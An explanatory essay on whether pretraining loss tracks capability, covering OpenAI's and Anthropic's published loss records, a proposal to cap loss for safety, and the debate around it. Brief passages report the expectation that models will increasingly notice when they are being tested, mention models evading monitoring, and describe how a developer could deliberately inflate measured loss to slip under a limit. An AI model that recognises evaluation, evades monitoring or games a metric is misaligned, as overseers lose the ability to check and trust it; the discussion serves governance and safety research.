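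Fine-tuning can also hide differences between base models. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) compared models with 16 million parameters and perplexities from 89 to 384. After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the models all scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Models with random parameters and no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6, so the test could not detect any benefit from pretraining. When a study finds no link between loss and fine-tuned scores, the reason may be that its fine-tuning test cannot detect differences between the base models.

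### When lower loss still helps

These studies don't show that developers should ignore loss. Zeng and colleagues note that larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and better results after fine-tuning, and they limit their criticism to models of the same size. Han and colleagues found that, even among models differing only in weight decay, those with lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning, although they had too few models to measure the relationship well. They expect that in models that are very large or trained for very long, a much lower loss may matter more than the ability to adapt.

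The same distinction appears in chemical language models. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of chemical formulas written as text. Larger models had lower loss and usually predicted the properties of molecules better after fine-tuning. Training a given model for longer also lowered its loss, but soon stopped improving its predictions after fine-tuning.

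After using loss to rule out weak base models, a developer should compare the remaining candidates by their pass@N on tasks with checkable answers, using several values of N because the ranking can change with N. In the two-route example, the later model had the higher pass@1 but solved fewer networks in five attempts.

Developers can't calculate the coverage profile for ordinary text, because they don't know the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved copies of a model instead. A copy's score is the largest share of validation responses to which any one other copy gives at least N times the probability that it does, and the copy with the lowest score wins. In the 90/10 experiment, the tournament picked copies with better pass@N than selecting for the lowest KL divergence. When a model is learning from a stronger one whose probabilities are available, the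 developer can estimate coverage relative to the stronger model directly.

For fine-tuning, the most direct test is a short trial on each remaining candidate. The developer should tune the learning rate separately for each one, because Springer and colleagues found that the best rate can change with the amount of pretraining. The trial should test older abilities as well as the new task. It takes little extra compute to fine-tune a model with random parameters in the same way. If the random model scores as well as the candidates, as it did in the experiment by Großer and colleagues, the developer can't tell from the trial which base model is better.

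## Loss as a yardstick for the strongest models

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published several years of losses for their base models. Developers rarely release such figures, so most research on loss and ability has used small or public models. Anyone can use the two records to compare the loss of some of the strongest models with what those models could do after post-training. The records also started an argument about whether developers should treat loss as a limit and stop training better predictors until they can monitor such models properly.

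### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measures loss on its own code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes, quotes OpenAI staff explaining that this code makes good validation text because they know it isn't public. They joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository for all of an organisation's code.

The record in Pachocki's post starts with GPT-3.5. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 nats per token and GPT-4.5 about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The exponential of minus the loss is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the actual next tokens. This mean was 40% for GPT-4o and 42% for GPT-4.5.

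Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, where that mean would be about 50%. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. In it, Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that by then the main current methods of checking models' alignment will work less well and models will notice more often that they are being tested or trained.

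Loss did not fall steadily across OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, which GPT-5.5 later roughly matched. Losses generally fell again from GPT-5.3 onward, and GPT-6.2's loss was much lower than GPT-5.2's. An unreleased internal model had an even lower loss.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check the reasoning a model writes out.

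He names four problems with his own proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Different developers' losses are hard to compare.
- Loss is remote from the evaluations that developers can act on.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach.

The unknown floor makes it hard to choose a limit, because nobody can tell how much of the remaining loss is avoidable.

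### Why the loss began to fall faster

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.70 would take eight years at the slower rate and a little over one year at the faster rate.

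The factor of seven is uncertain because the steeper line covers only a few months. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Even the low end of that range would be remarkable if it reflected a lasting change in the rate of progress. Under the usual scaling law, the avoidable loss is proportional to C^−η, where C is training compute. If C grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall in nats is smaller than the last. For the fall to become seven times as steep, the yearly growth factor would have to be raised to at least the seventh power. If effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) had been doubling every year,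 it would have to start growing at least 128-fold a year, which no developer could sustain for long.

A one-off catch-up is easier to believe. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. OpenAI was widely known to have had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date matches the bend in METR's fit. gw suggests, without claiming to know, that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then put its unused computing power into a few larger runs in quick succession.

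This account makes the acceleration look much smaller. METR's two lines imply a total fall of about 0.16 over the two delayed years and the nine months after February 2026. That averages 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate. The account also suggests that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

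Anthropic's record gives some support to the catch-up explanation. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. So part of the sharp change in OpenAI's trend comes from an unusually slow period at that company. But if Anthropic's speed-up is real, a backlog at OpenAI can't explain it.

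The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. One of his reasons is that newer models were trained with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on code without an equal gain in other abilities. This is plausible because training text strongly affects the relation between loss and ability. Raschka also lists the share of code in the training mix as one of the choices that may still bring gains. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be, and notes that OpenAI admits its validation text is small.

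The tokenizer may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before would have a loss of 0.905 per token instead of 0.860. That increase could cancel two years of progress at the slower rate. But the switch came in 2024, so it could only make the early part of the curve too flat and can't account for a steep fall that began in 2026.

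Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. That would help show how much of the recent fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

### Capability scores that sped up at other times

According to METR, neither its own index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a break in trend in early 2026. ECI, the best-known summary measure of ability, is a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. If loss were a complete measure of ability, other measures of ability should also have sped up at that time.

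In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist observes that the highest ECI score had already begun rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI's models. The growth of Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same boost, and that Anthropic got it later.

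OpenAI's capability scores therefore began rising faster while its loss was almost flat, and when its loss did start to improve faster, there was no visible change in the scores. This is strong evidence that much of the progress in finished models came from something other than better next-token prediction.

According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, developers in 2024 also used more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer, and models began to write out long reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's fourth measure of progress, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have sped up under such restrictions because reinforcement learning had not focused on them.

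Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offer a possible explanation for the missing break in 2026. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a large number of output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Improving either one raises benchmark scores, so scores can keep rising at the same speed if progress shifts from one to the other.

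In an invented example, ECI might rise by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, better use of output tokens adds 13 points and better prediction adds 2. In the second year, better use of output tokens adds 5 and better prediction adds 10. The loss would fall much faster in the second year, but the ECI trend would be a straight line.

The explanation is a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. If it is correct, tests that allow only short answers with no written reasoning should show that OpenAI's models improved unusually fast in 2026.

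### Equal loss and a 22-point difference

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, gave the company's reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone as a limit. His main evidence is a comparison between OpenAI's losses and AECI, a general capability score that Anthropic calculates.

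| Model | Loss of base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. The near-identical losses suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had the same base model or very similar ones. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after the point at which developers measure the loss.

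Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is stronger evidence against using loss as a yardstick, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If developers had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

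The same table also contains some evidence that loss is a useful measure. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. Neither was a reasoning model, so their post-training was more alike than that of GPT-4.5 and o3. Better prediction may well have caused much of the gain, although GPT-4.5 came later and could have benefited from other improvements.

The figures also don't conflict with the many studies in which loss predicted the scores of base models, because those studies mostly tested models before post-training. Kaplan compares the loss before post-training with the score after it, so the gap includes everything the developer did in between. Finding out what a finished model can do requires testing that model.

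AECI also has limits, since it is one company's score and, like any benchmark index, depends on which tasks it includes. If those tasks resemble the ones developers use in reinforcement learning, the index will show a large gain from reinforcement learning, while other tasks might show a smaller one.

The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not directly comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' loss curves fall, but they can't tell which company has the better predictor.

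### A test on 19 open-weight models

Researchers can measure the loss of open-weight models because the developers release the parameters. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) uses such measurements to estimate how quickly models improve when the base model's loss stays the same. The sample included every reasoning model with an ECI score and a public base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available hardware. The 19 models in the sample have 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

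Ivanov fitted the equation

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

where the loss is that of the base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and the release date is that of the post-trained model. The constant c is the yearly improvement at fixed loss. Its estimated value was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

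The equation explained 90% of the variation in ECI, so loss and release date together were a good guide to a finished model's score, at least across models of such different sizes. Two models with equal loss released a year apart would differ by about 7 points on average.

The 6.9 points include more than better post-training, because release date is a proxy for every improvement over those 18 months that loss doesn't capture, such as pretraining data that suits the benchmarks better. The sample is also small, and restricting it to one company's models changed the estimate more than other checks did, although 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

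Ivanov repeated the analysis with loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other text, using three datasets for each. All the text was newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice among them made little difference to the result.

This partly counters Ord's objection that OpenAI's use of code is misleading. But Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models, and losses on single datasets, like the small one OpenAI used, didn't always correlate so strongly. The result also differs from the earlier comparison of models trained on C4 and RedPajama, where the choice of validation text determined which models looked better at a given loss. Recent open-weight models may have more similar training data, which would make the choice of text less important.

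### Why a good measure can make a poor limit

So far, developers have tried to make the loss as low as possible, so a model with a high loss has nearly always been weak. If models had to stay above a minimum loss, a developer with a strong model would benefit from a higher measured loss, and a high loss would no longer be good evidence of weakness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

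Raising the loss is also much easier than lowering it. A model can get a low loss on text outside its training data only by predicting that text well, but a developer can raise the loss by making the model predict any chosen part of the text badly.

Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model assigns a probability of zero to every token that contains a Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one such token in the validation text makes the average loss infinite. The model could still write programs and prove theorems, as long as it avoided words and names with a Z.

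An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a developer could use the same trick less obviously. Suppose tokens with a Z make up 0.5% of the validation text, and the developer divides their probabilities by a million. The loss on each of those tokens rises by ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The average loss rises by between 0.06 and 0.07 nats, which is equivalent to about five months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

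Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the pretraining code and datasets to look for such tricks. Auditors could also give the model a short round of extra training to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They would need technical skill and extensive access.

Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. A developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in hidden words, change the tokenizer, or add training data that raises the loss in a way that is hard to undo. Each could be a trick or an honest attempt to build a better model. Training a model to fill in hidden words can raise its loss but improve its results after fine-tuning, and so can high weight decay. Under a limit, developers would have good reason to look for more methods like these.

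In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that a base model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, although he agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be simple. Keeping the dataset secret would make it harder to sabotage the loss on particular text, but it would not stop a general trick like the missing Z.

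A shared limit would also require companies to measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on loss per token could therefore stop an Anthropic model but allow an OpenAI model that predicts text equally well. Several people at OpenAI answered that Pachocki had not made a detailed proposal and that adjusting for the tokenizer was easy. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would remove most of the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare one dataset for testing every company's models.

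Developers could also respect the limit and put their effort elsewhere. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage.

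### The case for a limit anyway

Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, accept most of these criticisms but still conclude that a limit on loss would be better than none. In the simple version they consider, companies would stop training models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They want AI progress to slow now because they think alignment, security and society are not ready for AI systems that improve themselves. For slowing progress, it matters less that nobody can say which abilities appear at which loss.

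Ivanov's estimate gives a rough idea of how much a limit might slow progress. If open-weight models could improve only at the rate seen at fixed loss, a gain that now takes one year would take almost two. Ivanov concludes that, if the result also applies to the strongest closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

"At most" is too strong, because the estimate comes from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a cap, they might move more people and computers to post-training, which would make progress faster than the estimate suggests. But post-training might also run out of easy gains without better base models, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen good responses that a base model already produces sometimes. The cap would then slow progress by more than half.

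Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human, and that such a system could then build more capable models despite the cap. They therefore think that a lasting slowdown would have to restrict more than loss. They reply that the objection about reinforcement learning shows the proposal is incomplete, which is a reason to add to it. They would reject the proposal only if a limit on loss made companies less willing to accept other measures, and they expect the benefit of having any real standard to outweigh that risk.

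They give a similar answer to the problem of manipulation. They expect people to notice the most blatant tricks and hope companies would then improve the standard. That depends on a reasonable third party to apply the standard, and Pachocki's post doesn't name one.

Their more serious worry is that companies would keep inventing better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If someone stole those methods, or if a company abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump towards the level they would have reached without it. Almost every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem. For instance, a company that agrees to use less of its computing power for AI research can later switch that power back to research. Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit is harmful only if the sudden jump does more damage than the extra time was worth. They would support the proposal more strongly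 if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

Stein-Perlman has the same worry but would instead limit AI research directly, preferably by capping computing power. He thinks restricting models by their capability is the wrong approach, whatever the measure. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

Kaplan would instead track pretraining loss together with the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could be combined with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait for some time after training a frontier model before using it internally to develop stronger AI. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators.

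Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their two posts might suggest, since Pachocki also wants limits based on loss "and other measurements". They differ mainly on how much loss should count. Pachocki makes it central because he believes that better compression is the main way new and surprising capabilities emerge. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 are hard to reconcile with that belief unless the base model already had the abilities and reinforcement learning only made them usable.

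Lorica notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. This gives it a practical advantage over the capability scores that Kaplan would add. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can't measure further improvement, and evaluators have to write a harder one. OpenAI has been able to measure loss on the same held-out code from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2.

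## Is likelihood or capability the objective of pretraining?

Developers pretrain a model by making it predict text, but they pay for pretraining because they want a model that can do useful work. Whether likelihood or capability is the objective depends partly on what "objective" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

The likelihood of a text is the probability a model assigns to the whole text. Its logarithm equals minus the loss times the number of tokens, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the loss on that text.

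### Four meanings of "objective"

| Meaning | Example for a base model meant for programmers |
|---|---|
| Training loss: the function whose gradient updates the parameters | Average negative log probability of the next token in the training text |
| Selection criterion: the measure researchers use to choose data, architecture and settings | Loss on private code, or the share of programming problems solved |
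| Purpose: what the developer pays for | A product that writes working software |
| The model's own goal: whatever the trained model pursues, if anything | Unknown |

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1 for the token that came next and p for every other token.

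In the sentence about the train to Leeds, the model gave "forty" a probability of 0.1, so the update pushes the score for "forty" up with a strength of 0.9. If the model gave "ten" a probability of 0.3, the same update pushes the score for "ten" down with a strength of 0.3, although "ten" would have been a sensible continuation. Whether a continuation is true or useful affects the update only through the choice of training text.

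The training objective doesn't settle what the trained model pursues. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that people wrongly infer a system's goal from the signal that trained it. He says that in reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not include any thought of reward. He concludes that a network trained with rewards need not come to seek reward, though many researchers assumed it would. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim.

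Selection also can't favor one behavior over another if the two always occur together. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects. Turner says a similar point applies to updates from a loss.

The argument shows that an inference is invalid, but its conclusion, that a network learns to pursue reward, could still be true. Turner allows that some learning algorithms might produce such networks. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which strengthen rewarded actions without using a model of the environment to plan.

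Ordinary pretraining gives even less reason to expect a model to pursue low loss as a goal. The training text is fixed in advance, so the model's output can't change what it has to predict. Training therefore never reinforces a tendency to make the world more predictable.

### The case for likelihood

One can define the objective of a training process as the quantity its updates improve. In pretraining, that quantity is the likelihood of the training text, because nothing else enters the gradient. Researchers also choose many settings by this measure, and Han and colleagues note that most studies of hyperparameters and scaling laws use only the base model's validation loss. On this view, the objective of pretraining is likelihood, and any ability the model gains is a by-product.

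In remarks transcribed in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said it preferred loss to benchmarks because a model trained on the whole internet may already have seen the test questions, so its score may partly reflect memory. The team therefore measured loss on held-out text, but warned that if this text is too similar to the training text, a change that helps the model memorise will look like a gain in intelligence. Weights & Biases' summary of the discussion, *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, describes held-out loss as the team's core metric.

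Other developers judge their methods by loss too. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. It then trained with ten times as much compute and beat every public base model on perplexity.

This is good evidence that loss is often the selection criterion, but that doesn't make loss the purpose of pretraining. The GPT-4.5 team used loss as a proxy for intelligence. They said that lower loss meant greater intelligence, and they preferred loss to contaminated tests because they thought it tracked intelligence better.

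A developer who only wanted a low loss could easily get one by training and testing on repetitive text. Code is much easier to predict than mathematics, but developers still train on mathematics.

### The case for capability

On the opposite view, the objective is whichever aim developers favor when likelihood and capability conflict. Developers pay for pretraining because of what the resulting models can do, so they have reason to adopt a different corpus or loss function if it gives better task results, even when the ordinary next-token loss gets worse. If they do, capability was the objective and likelihood was only a means to it.

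Whether capability guides pretraining decisions is an empirical question, and the answer varies within a single company. Han and colleagues point out that different teams may handle pretraining and post-training, sometimes at different times. The pretraining team picks a "best" base model by its loss, and others adapt it later. Capability may be the company's purpose even if it affects none of the pretraining team's decisions. Looped models have likewise been neglected because of their worse perplexity.

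Capability is also harder to define than likelihood because it covers many tasks, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred evaluations of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan used AECI in a post a few days later, but that still leaves open the question of which tasks to include.

### One process inside another

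A third answer is that both are objectives, at different levels. Write c for everything the researchers choose: the corpus, the architecture, the loss function and the settings. Then

inner loop: θ(c) = the parameters that training reaches by lowering the loss L_c

outer loop: choose the c for which S(θ(c)) is best

where S is the selection criterion. The inner loop is automatic and makes hundreds of thousands of small updates. The outer loop consists of people comparing models and deciding what to train next. A model's abilities depend on both, since the updates respond only to L_c, and researchers chose L_c partly for its results.

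The outer loop usually passes on much less information than the inner loop. Choosing the best of 25 corpora conveys at most log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, while the inner loop sets millions or billions of parameters. That choice can still matter a great deal, because it determines the training data for every update. A filter that accepts or rejects each document conveys far more information than a single choice among corpora.

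A weakness of this answer is that it doesn't say what S is. If researchers make every choice by loss, both loops select for likelihood and the distinction has no practical effect. The outer loop also isn't a careful search, since researchers test few options, mostly on small models, and rely on judgement for the rest. Pretraining therefore selects for capability only to the extent that researchers compare models by what they can do.

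### Choosing the training text

The choice of corpus is the clearest case in which likelihood and capability differ as objectives. Maximising likelihood is not a complete objective until someone chooses the text. The best predictor of one corpus is not the best predictor of another, so filtering the text changes which model has the lowest loss. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they can't be used to decide between two corpora.

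Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, compared 25 pretraining corpora. Some were different collections of web text, and others were the same collection with different filters, or with code or Reddit posts removed. They trained 1,050 models, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each combination of corpus and size. They counted one corpus as better than another if its billion-parameter models had higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, regardless of their loss on general text.

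Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which corpus would be better at the largest model size for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. Training a model with 150 million parameters takes around 2% of the compute needed for the largest. Eight methods based on scaling laws, most of which predicted loss first and then accuracy, did no better for the same compute.

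When the small models were too weak for their accuracy to be informative, Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora by the probability the models assigned to the correct answers. This raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from about chance to 80%. Ranking by the combined probability of the right and wrong answers often worked just as well, possibly because a high total shows that a model was trained on text about the subject. For models closer to the target size, accuracy was usually the better guide.

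For two mathematics benchmarks, the probability that smaller models assigned to correct answers didn't predict the larger models' accuracy. It did predict the probability that the larger models assigned to correct answers, with over 80% of decisions correct. Magnusson and colleagues ask whether using this probability as the target instead of accuracy could be justified. A developer who switched only because probability was easier to predict would be selecting for likelihood instead of capability.

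The experiment covers one ratio of tokens to parameters and fairly easy benchmarks, so the 80% may not hold for the largest models. But it shows that developers can choose a corpus based on ability alone, while every model in the experiment is trained to lower its next-token loss.

A defender of likelihood can reply that researchers could choose a corpus by how well it trains a model to predict one fixed validation text. The GPT-4.5 team described their method in nearly this way, but said the held-out text should be "thought to be good data". Someone has to decide what counts as good, and the obvious reason to choose well-written code over spam is that predicting code well seems to accompany useful abilities.

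The MIDAS models predicted text very slightly worse than standard models but did much better on maths word problems. A developer who wanted only to maximise likelihood would keep the standard models, while one who wanted a system for mathematics would switch to the MIDAS models.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Researchers can also change the training loss. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens from each position:

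L_n = −Σ_t Σ_i ln p(token t+i | tokens up to t), for i from 1 to n

A shared network processes the text, and n separate output layers each predict one of the next n tokens. After training, the model needs only the output layer for the next token to generate text. To keep the number of parameters the same, the researchers removed a layer from the shared network for each output layer they added.

The 13-billion-parameter multi-token model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP than an ordinary model of the same size. Multi-token training made very small models worse. The table gives the share of problems that 7-billion-parameter models solved on the first attempt.

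| Training text | Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens of code | 1 | 30.0% | 22.8% | 2.8% |
| 200 billion | 4 | 33.8% | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| 1 trillion, in four passes | 1 | 40.7% | 31.7% | 5.4% |
| 1 trillion, in four passes | 4 | 43.1% | 31.6% | 4.3% |

The gains were smaller after more training, and there were none on the introductory APPS problems. On ordinary language, predicting four tokens lowered scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks, although it improved summaries. On GSM8K, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion training tokens but hurt after 500 billion.

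Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that training a model to predict the next n tokens, instead of only one, gives more weight to "choice points", tokens that determine how the text will continue. Suppose a program can continue in two ways, and everything after the choice follows from it. The later tokens are easy to predict once the model has seen the choice, but hard to predict from earlier positions. When n = 4, the model has to anticipate the choice in 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 predictions, or n(n + 1)/2 in general. An unimportant token counts in only n predictions, here 4. This would partly correct for the fact that decisive tokens are rare and hardly affect the average loss.

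Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens at once, so it still maximises a likelihood. A perfect next-token predictor already determines the right probabilities for every later token, so the extra terms in the loss don't change what an ideal model would predict next, but they do change which imperfect model training reaches. The likelihood view is therefore compatible with the method but doesn't easily explain why anyone would adopt it. Gloeckle and colleagues recommend it because models trained this way write better programs and can generate text up to three times as fast.

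According to AfterQuery's *What Happens During Model Pre-Training*, DeepSeek found consistent improvements from multi-token prediction and discarded the extra prediction mechanism after training. Most other developers have not publicly adopted multi-token prediction, and Olmo 3, a later model, used ordinary next-token prediction. *LightMTP* (2026) cites newer proposals in which models predict concepts or summaries of upcoming text.

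### Training on selected tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) stopped training on many of the tokens. They first tracked the loss on individual tokens while a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on mathematical web pages. Loss fell clearly for only 26% of the tokens. It was already low for 51%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%.

They then trained a reference model on a small set of high-quality mathematical text and calculated, for each token,

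excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Some invented values show how this works:

| Token | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step of a calculation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Random digit in a web address | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | No |
| End of a common phrase | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | No |

The random digit has a high loss, but the reference model can't predict it either, so there is probably little to learn. The skipped tokens stay in the model's context, but the model gets no update for predicting them.

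Lin, Gou and colleagues trained language models on only selected tokens from a text. The smaller model trained on 60% of the tokens and averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on every token of the same text. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.2% when trained on 70% of the tokens and 55.8% when trained on all of them. Lower loss on the selected tokens went with higher scores on GSM8K and MATH, but lower loss on the other tokens did not. The researchers conclude that lowering the loss on every token isn't necessary.

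Much of the gain seems to depend on the reference model's text, which included hand-picked data and text written by GPT models. With a reference model trained on the same web pages as the main model, and a different rule for selecting tokens, the average gain on six benchmarks was at most 3.3 points. The large improvement therefore comes partly from reference text that steers training towards the kind of mathematics the developer wants, and not just from skipping noise.

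*Rho-1* shows that pretraining does not have to maximise the likelihood of its whole corpus. Its loss is still a negative log probability, but each token has a weight of one or zero, based on a judgement about which text is worth learning from. In the two-loop description, the researchers used the outer loop to put part of their purpose into L_c.

### Rewards for correct predictions

Some newer methods still train on text but replace the next-token prediction loss with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote out its reasoning before predicting what came next in a text. It received a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text and 0 if it didn't. The model made eight attempts at each position, and training made the successful ones more likely.

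This reward is not likelihood. Suppose the next token is "was" 60% of the time and "is" 40% of the time:

| Model | Expected reward | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "was" 60% of the time and "is" 40% | 0.52 | 0.67 nats |
| Always predicts "was" | 0.60 | Infinite |

When training rewards correct guesses, the model with the lowest possible loss doesn't earn the most reward. Such training raises the share of correct guesses but doesn't reward realistic probabilities for the alternatives.

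On text from competition mathematics, the trained model predicted 23.75% of the hardest group of tokens correctly. Before this training, the model predicted 20.43% correctly with ordinary prediction and 1.41% when it reasoned first. The training also raised scores on MMLU-Pro from 68.9% to 71.1% and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, from 36.1% to 39.0%.

For comparison, Dong and colleagues gave the same starting model more ordinary next-token training on the same text. Its score on reasoning questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, and further reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0%. The model trained with rewards scored 56.3%, then 58.3% after further reinforcement learning. The test had only 200 questions, so the 5-point advantage over the starting model is uncertain. But the fall to 10.7% is far too large to be chance, which shows that ordinary next-token training can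 severely damage an ability the model already has.

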